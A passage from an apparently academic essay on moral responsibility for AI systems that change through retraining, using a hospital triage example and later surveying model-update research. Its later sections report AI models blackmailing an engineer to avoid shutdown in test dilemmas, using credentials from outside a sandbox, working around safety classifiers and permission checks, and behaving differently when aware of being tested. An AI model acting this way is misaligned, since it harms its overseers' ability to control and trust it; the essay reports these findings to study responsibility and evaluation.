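An organisation that retrains its component every night can't hold a meeting about each version, so it would need to take responsibility for a range of versions before they exist. People do something similar when they adopt a procedure without knowing its result, such as tossing a coin to make a decision. Chuck also knew, at least roughly, what sort of person he was trying to become. Both cases differ from nightly retraining, however, because the coin has only two possible results and Chuck directed the process himself.

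It is not obvious that an organisation can have the beliefs that taking responsibility requires. One solution is to name people who hold them on its behalf, and another is to treat the organisation itself as an agent. *Socializing Responsibility* argues that several individuals or institutions can together make up one agent, which may be responsible for morally significant outcomes. On either approach, the beliefs would have to guide what the organisation does, so a promise in a contract that none of its staff know about wouldn't count.

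Fischer and Ravizza's conditions suggest three requirements for accepting responsibility in advance. First, the organisation must be able to affect which versions go into use. A hospital that can't postpone, reject or reverse an update is like the sailor with the broken rudder, though it can still switch the system off. Second, the organisation must accept that patients and staff may fairly hold it to account for any version within the range. Third, it needs evidence about the whole range and a way to tell whether a given version falls inside it.

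The evidence is the hardest part. Suppose a provider runs 20 trial updates, and all of them stay within limits agreed with the hospital. If each update independently has probability *p* of breaching the limits, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the trials can't rule out a breach rate of about one update in seven. It would take 299 successful trials, with no failures, to rule out a rate above 1 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one breach in 30 nightly updates is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.

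A good record is therefore weak grounds for accepting future versions, especially if an outbreak changes the model's training data. The hospital would have much better grounds if someone tested every version before use and rejected those outside the limits. It would then be accepting a procedure it has evidence about, and each night's model would be the hospital's own because that model had passed the tests. Regulators can approve plans for future changes in a similar way, but legal approval doesn't by itself show that anyone has taken responsibility.

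With these safeguards, a provider or hospital can plausibly own a limited range of future versions, but not an unlimited one, because its evidence can never cover every version. Accepting responsibility early may also help create the control that ownership requires. A hospital that knows it will have to answer for next month's model has a reason to demand both test results and the power to refuse an update.

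### Organisations that look away or refuse

The tracing condition is easier to satisfy than the ownership condition. Suppose a provider's chief engineer has access to a complete log of every update but never opens it. The engineer could understand the log, and could understand that others may hold them responsible. This case satisfies tracing but not ownership, because the engineer has formed no beliefs about the recent versions and has taken responsibility for none of them.

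Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement describes actual control better, since a log that nobody reads doesn't help anyone steer the component. But it seems to reward ignoring changes to the component. If the engineer doesn't own the new mechanism, the provider can say that the mechanism's actions were not under the engineer's guidance control.

A principle from Fischer and Ravizza limits this excuse. As Taylor explains, a drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons by the time he hits a child, but he is still responsible if he was responsive when he chose to drink and could reasonably be expected to know where it might lead. Likewise, an engineer who decides in March to stop reading the logs can be responsible for harm in June if that harm was foreseeable. The principle explains why the people identified by the tracing condition, who could have understood, may be at fault if they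 did not.

Neal Judisch objects to the ownership condition. He describes an agent who thinks he is responsible, and appears to be, but whose belief isn't based on evidence in the way Fischer and Ravizza require. Judisch concludes that people can be responsible without meeting their conditions. An example might be a hospital director who accepts a new version because the sales presentation was impressive. It would be strange to excuse the director because the decision rested on poor evidence.

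The objection is persuasive about the director's responsibility for adopting the model, which was an ordinary decision. It is less persuasive about control of the model's later behaviour, which the director knows almost nothing about. Blame may also belong elsewhere. According to *Socializing Responsibility*, individuals may believe "virtuously but falsely" because of how signs of reliability are distributed in society, and institutions may be responsible for that. A nurse does nothing wrong by trusting an official notice that an update has passed its tests, even if the notice is false.

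Judisch also argues that people can't escape responsibility simply by rejecting the idea that anyone deserves praise or blame. A supplier could try something similar by declaring that it accepts no responsibility for its model after an update. An insincere declaration would change nothing, because ownership depends on what people believe. But if the supplier's staff sincerely believed it, they would fail the second condition and so would not be responsible.

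Fischer and Ravizza at first defended this result for Phil, saying he lacks a kind of "self-engagement". By 2006 Fischer was willing to drop the second condition, so that taking responsibility would require only a well-founded belief that one's choices have effects in the world. In *Precis of My Way*, he added that he could do without the subjective element if necessary. Dropping the second condition seems right for organisations. A supplier that knows its retraining changes how hospitals treat patients should not be able to disown the results by thinking of itself as beyond blame.

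### The verdict on the triage case

Two parties changed the component in the triage case, and neither seems to have taken responsibility for the combined result. The provider chose to retrain the model every night and insisted that the system was still the same, which is some evidence that it accepted the retrained versions as its own. The hospital's data engineers presumably accepted their own changes too, but neither party seems to have kept track of what the other was doing.

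Changes that are harmless separately can produce an unexpected decision together. Suppose the model gives patients high priority if they score at least 60. To reduce a disparity, the provider adds 5 points for everyone over 75. The engineers, worried about the same disparity, lower the threshold to 55. Consider a 78-year-old whose original score is 50. With only the provider's change, the patient has 55 points, needs 60, and gets low priority. With only the engineers' change, the patient has 50 points, needs 55, and still gets low priority. With both changes, the patient has the 55 points needed for high priority. Each party could have tested its own change thoroughly and still missed this.

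Having allowed the engineers to make changes doesn't help the provider much. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that someone can be fully, though not necessarily solely, blameworthy for what another person freely does if they intentionally created the circumstances for the action in a way that caused it. Offering an interface probably doesn't meet this condition, because it permitted the changes without causing any particular one. If hospital managers gave the engineers access and pressed them to shorten the queue by any means, the managers would come closer to meeting it. That would not make the engineers less blameworthy, because blame on this account is not a fixed amount for people to divide.

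The clinicians' position was most like Mary's. They worked with a mechanism that others had altered, and they learned from a review of old charts that something was wrong. If they knew nothing of the changes, they had not taken responsibility for the altered mechanism during that month, so they lacked guidance control of decisions to the extent that these depended on it. They still owned their judgment whenever they checked or overruled the output. After the review, they could have taken responsibility for the altered system if someone had explained the changes and shown them adequate tests. Those who said they no longer trusted it were declining that responsibility, which was reasonable given their evidence.

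On the ownership view, probably nobody had guidance control of the decisions that depended on the combined changes, even if the component was responding well to reasons at the time. The provider and the hospital may still be responsible for the outcome, as the drunk driver is, because they let two groups alter one component without requiring either to keep track of the other's changes. The conclusion would be different if they had agreed in January which changes each could make, and named someone to test the combined result every morning and withdraw it if necessary. That person, and the organisations that relied on their judgment, could then have owned every version that passed.

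## The view that only the system as it was at the time of the action matters

Every view so far needs a way to tell whether two versions of a component are the same kind of mechanism. In *Working with Fischer and Ravizza's Account of Moral Responsibility* (2006), Carl Ginet proposes avoiding this problem by leaving mechanisms out of the theory of responsibility and asking whether the agent was responsive to reasons at the time of the action. Applied to AI, this suggests that after a harmful decision, investigators should test the exact version that made it. Its resemblance to the certified version would be evidence about its behaviour but wouldn't settle who was responsible.

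### Ginet's proposal and Fischer's reply

Fischer and Ravizza test whether the mechanism is responsive, not whether the person is, and Taylor explains that they do so because of cases like the following. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo and would gladly switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked. Suppose there is also a demon, Jerry Garcia, who wants to hear the banjo and will take control of Zappa if he shows any sign of stopping. Garcia never has to act, so Zappa seems to play as freely as before. But with Garcia there, Zappa would keep playing the banjo whatever Hendrix said, so a test that asks what Zappa would have done would find him unresponsive.

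Ginet thinks they can get the same result without this move. Garcia could change what Zappa is disposed to do, but he hasn't done so. In a passage Fischer quotes, Ginet holds fixed "all the dispositional (i.e., counterfactual) properties he actually had" and asks how a person with those properties would have reacted. Zappa would have picked up the guitar, so he was responsive.

Fischer calls this a subtle idea and is open to it, but he suspects that the old problem will return. Anyone who applies the proposal must distinguish the actual agent from the one he might have become. Hendrix's request would also have changed Zappa a little, by giving him a new belief and a wish to please Hendrix. The theorist needs a reason to allow that change but exclude Garcia's, which seems to require an account of what kind of agent Zappa was.

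Ginet's proposal does make some cases easier. Fischer and Ravizza imagine Brown, who takes a drug called Plezu and would refuse it only if a very strong reason gave him more energy or focus. They say a different mechanism would then be operating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* reports Michael McKenna's objection that it could just as well be the same mechanism, which reacts only to strong reasons. Under the proposal, we don't need to settle which is right, because Brown already had the tendency to find extra energy. Some AI models similarly do more processing on harder requests, and an investigator could treat that tendency as part of the system.

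Ginet holds that responsibility requires responsiveness, and also that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Guidance control doesn't include the second requirement, so someone can accept his test for responsiveness without it.

### Testing the version that made the decision

Ginet was writing about people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven brought machines into the theory by counting them as part of people's mechanisms, so a theory without mechanisms has no obvious place for machines. One could instead treat the person and the system together as what acted, and ask how a clinician as she was that morning, using the triage system as it was that morning, would have responded to other reasons. Engineers can copy the system as it was then, but nobody can recreate the clinician's state.

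Suppose again that the hospital uses a language model, whose output is *f*(θ, *s*, *d*, *m*, *x*). The investigators should keep the weights θ, the standing instructions *s* and the stored notes *m* as they were, and vary the patient's information *x*. They shouldn't simply keep the retrieved documents *d*, because the system might have found different documents for a different patient. If *D* is the whole database and *R* is the search that picks documents from it, then *d* = *R*(*D*, *x*), and the output for an altered patient *x*′ is:

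*f*(θ, *s*, *R*(*D*, *x*′), *m*, *x*′)

The hospital therefore has to save the database and the search program as well as the documents the model read. If the model used a live count of free beds, the investigators need that morning's count. If the model writes notes after each patient, the investigators have to restore the old notes before every test, because each test would otherwise change the system for the next one.

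A component that learns from every patient has a new state after each one. If it takes up 10 gigabytes and the department sees 200 patients a day, saving every state takes 2 terabytes a day. The department could use less storage by saving one version each morning with an ordered log of the day's updates, provided that repeating the updates gives exactly the same result.

This method still raises questions of sameness, because investigators in July have to know that the system they are testing is the one that acted in June. For stored files, they can compare digital fingerprints, short codes that will almost certainly differ if the files do. That is much easier than showing that June's version was of the same kind as January's. But if nobody saved the version from 10 June, they may have to test those from 9 and 11 June and assume that the missing one was similar. That assumption could be wrong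 if, for example, engineers installed a bad update on the 10th and withdrew it overnight.

Unlike certifiers, investigators also know which reason was present in the case that went wrong. Todd and Tognazzini's Tony, who can't see one particular person's pain as a reason not to slap them, would pass most general tests. A certifier has to guess where such blind spots might be, but after a system has missed an older patient's breathlessness, investigators can test for that specific failure.

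### Which parts count as the system

Fischer's doubt becomes a practical problem when a system has several parts. Suppose the department's software limits the number of high-priority patients waiting to eight, and changes any further high priority to low. Eight are already waiting when another patient arrives, and the model itself gives her low priority. Like Garcia, the limit does not intervene. If investigators test the whole system, she gets low priority however severe they make her symptoms. If they remove the limit, they may find that the model responds appropriately to worse symptoms.

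Cyr and Tognazzini discuss a similar case, in which young Zoe fights off her older self, who has travelled back in time to kill her. Zoe couldn't have let her older self kill her, because her attacker would then never have existed, but she could have let a stranger do so. Zoe herself is the same in both cases. Cyr and Tognazzini conclude that one should examine how her kind of mechanism responds in other circumstances. By the same reasoning, investigators who want to know about the model should remove the limit, since the model would be the same in a hospital without one.

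Fischer and Ginet would probably disagree about whether anyone is responsible for the ninth patient's wait. In two cases they discuss, John sees a child drowning and walks on, unaware that sharks would have eaten him if he had jumped in. In one case the sharks swim freely, and in the other a man keeps them penned and would release them only if John jumped. Fischer and Ravizza hold John responsible for not saving the child only when the sharks are penned, because they disregard the release, which would have happened only if he had jumped. Ginet thinks John isn't responsible in either case. If the staff on duty couldn't override the limit, Ginet's view suggests that they weren't responsible for her wait, though the hospital might be, because it could have avoided setting the limit.

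Routing makes it harder to decide what to hold fixed. A provider may run several models and use a router, a program that chooses which model answers each request. Suppose the router sends short notes to a small model and long notes to a large one. A nurse writes a short note about a patient with a fever, and the small model gives the patient low priority. Would the system have responded differently if the patient had also been having chemotherapy, which makes a fever more dangerous? The small model ignores chemotherapy. But a note that mentioned it would have been longer, so the router would have sent it to the large model, which gives such patients high priority.

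The system fails the test if the investigators hold only the small model fixed, and it passes if they hold the router and both models fixed. "The system as it was" could describe either. Including the router seems better because the router, unlike Garcia, played a part in what happened. But the investigators should also report the small model's blind spot, since another nurse might mention chemotherapy in a very short note.

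They also need a record of which model answered. Suppose a different router sends 70 per cent of requests to model A and 30 per cent to model B, at random. For patients like this one, A wrongly gives low priority 2 per cent of the time and B does so 20 per cent of the time. Without a record, the probability that B made the mistake is:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.81

B is the likelier source, but there is still almost a one-in-five chance that it was A.

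### When the same version gives different answers

Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same version can answer the same request differently. A single trial therefore provides almost no evidence, and the randomness makes it too easy to find a case in which the system does otherwise.

Suppose investigators run the recorded case 1,000 times, and the patient gets high priority in 20 of the runs. They then make the breathlessness much worse and run the case another 1,000 times, and the patient again gets high priority in 20. The system sometimes does otherwise, but not because of the breathlessness. Cyr and Tognazzini similarly point out that it may be possible for a golfer to hit a hole-in-one without having the ability to do so. If the patient had instead gotten high priority in 900 of the second set of runs, that would have been good evidence that the system responds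 to worse breathlessness.

Smaller differences require more runs to detect. To distinguish a 30 per cent rate of high priority from a 35 per cent rate, investigators would need about 1,400 runs of each case, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The original mistake may be rare. If the saved version gives a breathless patient low priority in only 3 per cent of runs, the decision probably came from a responsive system that occasionally fails. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions allow for this, since a person can see a reason and not act on it. But with 100 similar patients a week, the hospital should expect about three such mistakes weekly, and someone is responsible for accepting that rate.

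As Cyr and Tognazzini argue, facts about what would happen in other cases do not make a mechanism responsive. So the system may have been responsive even if the hospital has lost the version that acted, though this will be harder to show.

Carolina Sartorio goes further than Ginet and explains responsibility entirely by the actual causes of an action, among which she counts absences. For example, Zappa played the banjo partly because Hendrix didn't ask for the guitar. Likewise, the absence of a fever might help cause a model to give a patient low priority. Her view fits an investigation into what happened, but it probably wouldn't save much testing, because the simplest way to find out whether the missing fever mattered to the model is to add one and run it again.

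### Ownership and permission to use the system

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes snapshot properties, which depend only on how something is at a given moment, from historical ones. Weight is a snapshot property, but being a genuine dollar bill is historical, because a perfect copy from the wrong press is still counterfeit. A component's responsiveness is more like weight, while its certification is more like being a genuine bill, since an uncertified version could behave exactly like the certified one.

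Harry Frankfurt holds that moral responsibility depends only on how things are at the time of the action. If a manipulator gives someone a new character, Frankfurt thinks that person is responsible for what they then do. On such a view, a complete test of the person and the system as they were at the time might settle whether the person is responsible. Fischer and Ravizza disagree because of their ownership condition, so for them, testing the version that acted can establish only that it was responsive.

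Ishtiyaque Haji holds that control depends only on the agent as it is at the time of the action, but he adds a separate requirement that a person's values be authentically their own, which depends on how they acquired them. Without adopting Haji's theory, investigators could make a similar division and report separately on whether the version was responsive and on who had accepted responsibility for it. Suppose two hospitals ran identical copies of a new version, one after studying its test results and the other without knowing that anything had changed. The copies would be equally responsive, but only the first hospital would have a good claim to have accepted responsibility for the version.

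Looking only at the moment of action would also excuse too many people, including the drunk driver who hits a child. If investigators find that an update left a component unable to respond to breathlessness, they still have to ask who installed the update and what the installers could have foreseen.

A hospital also cannot use this view to determine whether it may use next month's version, because no decision yet exists to investigate and the version itself may not exist. Tests before use can examine the system that will act if the component is frozen and its surroundings stay the same, but approving a changing component in advance depends on the transfer premise.

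### The verdict on the triage case

Suppose that near the end of the month the department gave a 78-year-old low priority. Investigators would need that night's model, but the provider's file alone might mislead them, because the hospital's engineers had made their own changes. As before, the provider had added 5 points for everyone over 75, and the engineers had lowered the threshold for high priority from 60 to 55. The patient scored 46 before any adjustment, and much worse breathlessness would have added 6 points.

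| Changes included in the test | Patient as recorded | With much worse breathlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's only | 51, needs 60: low | 57, needs 60: low |
| Engineers' only | 46, needs 55: low | 52, needs 55: low |
| Both | 51, needs 55: low | 57, needs 55: high |

All three tests reproduce the original decision, so getting the same answer doesn't prove that the investigators have the right version. Only the test with both changes shows that the system would have responded to worse breathlessness.

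On this view, the provider and the clinicians couldn't settle whether this decision was responsive to reasons by arguing about whether the system was still the certified one. The system might have been the same and failed to respond to an important reason, or substantially different and responded well. The certificate and the stable accuracy are evidence, but a direct test of the system as it was that night would be better. The result would apply to that hospital on that night, but not automatically to the other institutions that had licensed the system.

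If nobody kept the nightly versions and a record of the engineers' changes, the investigators would have to rely on other versions and argue about how similar they were. Even with complete records, they would have to find out who had accepted the combined system. The clinicians also had to decide whether to use it on their next shift, and a test of an earlier night's version would help only to the extent that the system had stayed the same since.

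## How much retraining changes behaviour and internal workings

How far the clinicians could rely on tests of an earlier version depends on how much an update usually changes, which neither the strict view nor the functional view predicts. The rate of 2 per cent of answers changing per update, in the example of gradual drift, was only an assumption. Experiments with language models provide better evidence, though few of them involve medical decisions, and a hospital's model might behave differently.

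### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the security flaw. On eight questions they had selected that were unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

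The control experiments are especially relevant to certification. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The assistant's code was equally flawed in both insecure datasets, so the broader change depended on the context in which the assistant supplied it. A hospital that checked only the answers in a supplier's training data could miss a difference like this.

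An update that trains few numbers can also have broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and training methods, including fine-tuning with a single rank-1 adapter. Suppose *W* is a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights. A rank-1 adapter replaces it with *W* + *ab*ᵀ, where *a* and *b* are lists of 5,000 numbers each. Training sets only these 10,000 numbers, but it may slightly change all 25 million weights in the table. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much an update matters.

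These results support the strict view's warning that retraining may change responses nobody meant to change, but they do not show that it usually does. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models when they repeated the training with different random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. This finding may differ from the more general description partly because the two use different standards, since an effect can appear in many model families without appearing in every run.

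Schreiber and Goldstein also saved versions during training and tested each one. The misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the task. In another experiment, with medical data, stopping early prevented the misalignment from spreading to untruthful answers in 67 per cent of cases. A supplier that watched only the task score would see it level off and might see no harm in continuing, although the later training could change the model's behaviour outside the task.

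Such a change is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The paper introduces a benchmark that compares each fine-tuned model with its base model on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless control. Suppose a base model misbehaves in 4 per cent of cases, the version trained on harmful data in 18 per cent and the version trained on the harmless control in 7 per cent. Harmful training raises the rate by 14 percentage points and harmless training by 3, so only 11 points seem to be due to the harmful content.

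The benchmark also reports capability and coherence, because a model that has become generally worse can look misaligned. A certifier would want to make the same distinction. A triage model that misses breathlessness because it now misreads many notes has a different fault from one that reads the notes correctly but gives breathlessness no weight.

Researchers disagree about how surprising emergent misalignment is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes the effect as generalisation from the training data and criticises explanations that treat the model as a person with a malicious character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

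If that holds more widely, it undermines the earlier example's assumption that every answer is equally likely to flip. Changes would be concentrated in certain areas, and a certifier might be able to find some of those areas before the update.

### Training that carries over and training that does not

Retraining can also improve behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of cases across three such tests.

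Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1 per cent. Examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked about as well as the larger set, with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though they trained the model to advise people rather than to act in a dilemma itself.

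The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. The two sets of examples covered the same sorts of problem, so nobody could have told from the training topics alone which update would work.

Success on the test was a poor predictor of behaviour elsewhere. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained to give advice had the best overall result on them. This is a practical example of the problem that equal scores pose for a functional view. It matters to people who rely on a model whether an update taught it to respond to a kind of reason or only to avoid the wrong choice in familiar dilemmas.

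In variants of a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so this result suggests that the original model was responding partly to the wrong thing. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under another name the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. No weights changed between these variants, so a frozen model can behave very differently in ways that a test with only one name would miss.

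Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. Training on a large, well-constructed collection of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another experiment, they further trained several versions of a smaller model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The versions already trained on the documents kept their advantage over the others.

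OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from similar training on documents. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, training on documents about aligned rather than misaligned AI made no substantial difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so neither result refutes the other. Together they suggest that judging an update requires knowing what training will follow it.

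The effect of retraining also depends on the training that came before it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had learned from beforehand. So if a supplier applies the same update to twelve hospitals' copies of a triage model that have already diverged, a successful test at one hospital is weak evidence about the other eleven.

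Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, at the same company, report more hopeful results. However, they tried many variants and describe those that worked best, so their findings show that broad improvement is possible, but not that it is typical.

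In these experiments, some narrow updates had effects far beyond their training examples, while others barely affected similar cases. A supplier therefore cannot establish that a new version responds to the same reasons just by showing that the retraining data covered one small topic.

### The prime-number dispute

When a provider replaces a model with a new version, outsiders often know only how the two versions behave. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the two models behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, while GPT-3.5's improved greatly.

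Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could get nearly every answer right by always answering "prime". When they tried composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 labelled almost all of them prime, and the June version labelled almost all of them composite. They concluded that the model's usual answer had changed, and that the test did not show a loss of ability.

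A balanced test would have revealed this. Suppose each version had given its favourite answer just as often to 500 composite numbers:

| | Primes right, of 500 | Composites right, of 500 | Total right, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March habit** | 488 | 12 | 500 |
| **June habit** | 12 | 488 | 500 |

The two versions would disagree on about 95 per cent of questions. A certifier who compared their answers would therefore see an enormous change, even though neither version's answers depend on whether the number is prime.

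However, Chen and colleagues later revised their study to include composite numbers, and still found a fall in GPT-4's accuracy, from 84 to 51 per cent. They attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The 84 per cent figure for March does not fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's result for that month. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the original test, but their criticism does not rule out a real decline in how well GPT-4 answered that particular request.

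A change in how a model usually behaves can matter for guidance control even if the model keeps its old abilities. If a triage model can still work out the right priority by reasoning step by step, but no longer does so in normal clinical use, its decisions have become less responsive. The remaining ability matters mainly because the supplier may be able to restore the old performance by changing the model's instructions.

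Another of the study's tests shows how an otherwise harmless formatting change can break a larger system. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could delete the marks, but if a hospital's software passed the output straight to another program, that program might fail even though the code itself was as good as before.

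### Version replacement in 2026

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a large change between versions of a model. Anthropic placed the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

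A different product, Claude Opus 5.5, had a rate of 3.3 per cent. On this test, Mythos 5.2 was much closer to Opus 5.5 than to its own predecessor, which is a reason not to rely on a product's name when deciding whether an old judgment still applies. But the resemblance was limited to one kind of conduct. In another test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3 per cent.

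Products can also behave differently when they use the same model. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a high-risk cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, responds instead. If sameness depended strictly on the shared model's parameters, both products would count as having the same mechanism, even though they respond differently to some requests.

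The sandbox rate fell so much that the models probably do differ, but a model may behave better because it has recognised a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for such recognition. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

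These figures cannot be subtracted directly from the sandbox result because they come from different tests. They leave open two explanations of good conduct. A model might leave someone else's credentials alone because it has no permission to use them, or because the situation looks like a test. Only the first would count as responding to the relevant reason, and good conduct that depends on the second might not carry over to ordinary use.

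Two versions of a model can perform similarly overall even though the newer one is better in some areas and worse in others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's results on standard safety evaluations were broadly comparable to those of its predecessor, Opus 5. In longer conversations, however, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The overall comparison would therefore be of little use to someone who used Opus 5 only to handle requests about surveillance.

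In agentic tests, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. This may resemble the prime-number case. A model that becomes more likely to comply with any request will do better on legitimate requests and worse on harmful ones, even if its ability to tell them apart has not changed. A certifier should therefore assess responses to both kinds of request together.

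Rare behaviour is harder to compare between versions. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes starting other agents with permission checks switched off. This happened in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. If an update doubled a rate of 1 in 10,000, an ordinary pre-release test could easily miss the change. Testers would need about 235,000 completions from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

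### How researchers compare the inside of two models

Researchers can also compare what happens inside a model before and after fine-tuning. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The simplest comparison is the difference *h*′(*x*) − *h*(*x*), where *h*(*x*) and *h*′(*x*) are a layer's activations for input *x* before and after fine-tuning. Researchers can test whether a difference affects the model's answer by copying activations from one model into the other, a method called activation patching.

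In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how language models keep track of objects. They gave a model a list of statements such as "the apple is in Box F" and asked what a particular box contained. In a base model, LLaMA-7B, they identified a circuit, a small group of connected parts that accounted for most of its performance on this task. They then looked for the same circuit in three fine-tuned versions.

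The same circuit was mainly responsible for tracking objects in those versions too. Two of them, fine-tuned on arithmetic, tracked objects considerably better than the base model. By patching activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model, Prakash and colleagues traced much of the improvement to better performance by parts of the existing circuit. On this evidence, the improvement did not require a new way of doing the task.

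The method starts with the old circuit and searches for it in the later models, so it is better at finding what survives than what is new. The circuit also did not account for all of the fine-tuned models' performance on the task, so other parts of those models may have started to contribute.

Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, examined small models with known abilities, such as counting how often a symbol occurs. Fine-tuning on a new task could make such an ability seem to vanish, but the researchers usually found that the model had learned only a small "wrapper" on top of the old ability, which altered how the model used it. They could restore the ability by removing the wrapper or by briefly retraining the model on a related task.

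Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define two models as using similar mechanisms if their predictions are unaffected by the same changes to the input. This definition is close to the tracking condition and does not require identifying particular circuits. Suppose two classifiers both identify wolves correctly, but removing the snow from the background changes only one classifier's answer. By this definition, they use different mechanisms, however similar their scores on ordinary photographs.

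They connect this definition to the models' parameters. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two models that both perform well, and consider the models along the straight line between them:

θ(*α*) = (1 − *α*)θ₁ + *α*θ₂, where *α* runs from 0 to 1.

Lubana and colleagues treat a large drop in performance somewhere along this line as a sign that the two models use different mechanisms. This test requires matching up the neurons first, because a difference in their order alone can also make the models in between perform badly. Lubana and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model relying on a misleading cue, even when the new training data no longer contain it.

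This definition would be useful for triage because it could reveal that a new version had started to respond to something irrelevant, such as which ambulance service brought the patient. But it isn't enough by itself to establish sameness for guidance control. Two versions might both ignore clothing and respond to breathlessness, yet one might give breathlessness much less weight. A certifier would also have to compare how strongly each version responded, and in which direction.

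### Internal features that survive changed conduct

Most of these early comparisons involved small models or a single task. Later researchers examined the internals of models whose behaviour had changed more dramatically. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) broke GPT-4o's activations down into more interpretable features and compared them before and after harmful fine-tuning. A feature associated with morally questionable characters became more active. Strengthening that feature in the original model made that model misaligned too, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly amplified something already there. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

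*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a related experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers found a direction in the original model's activations that corresponded to honesty. They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned, and then used the direction from the *original* model to steer the fine-tuned one towards honesty. They tried two methods of steering:

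| | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% or 20.8% |
| Mean alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 or 60.6 |
| Honesty score | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% or 74.6% |

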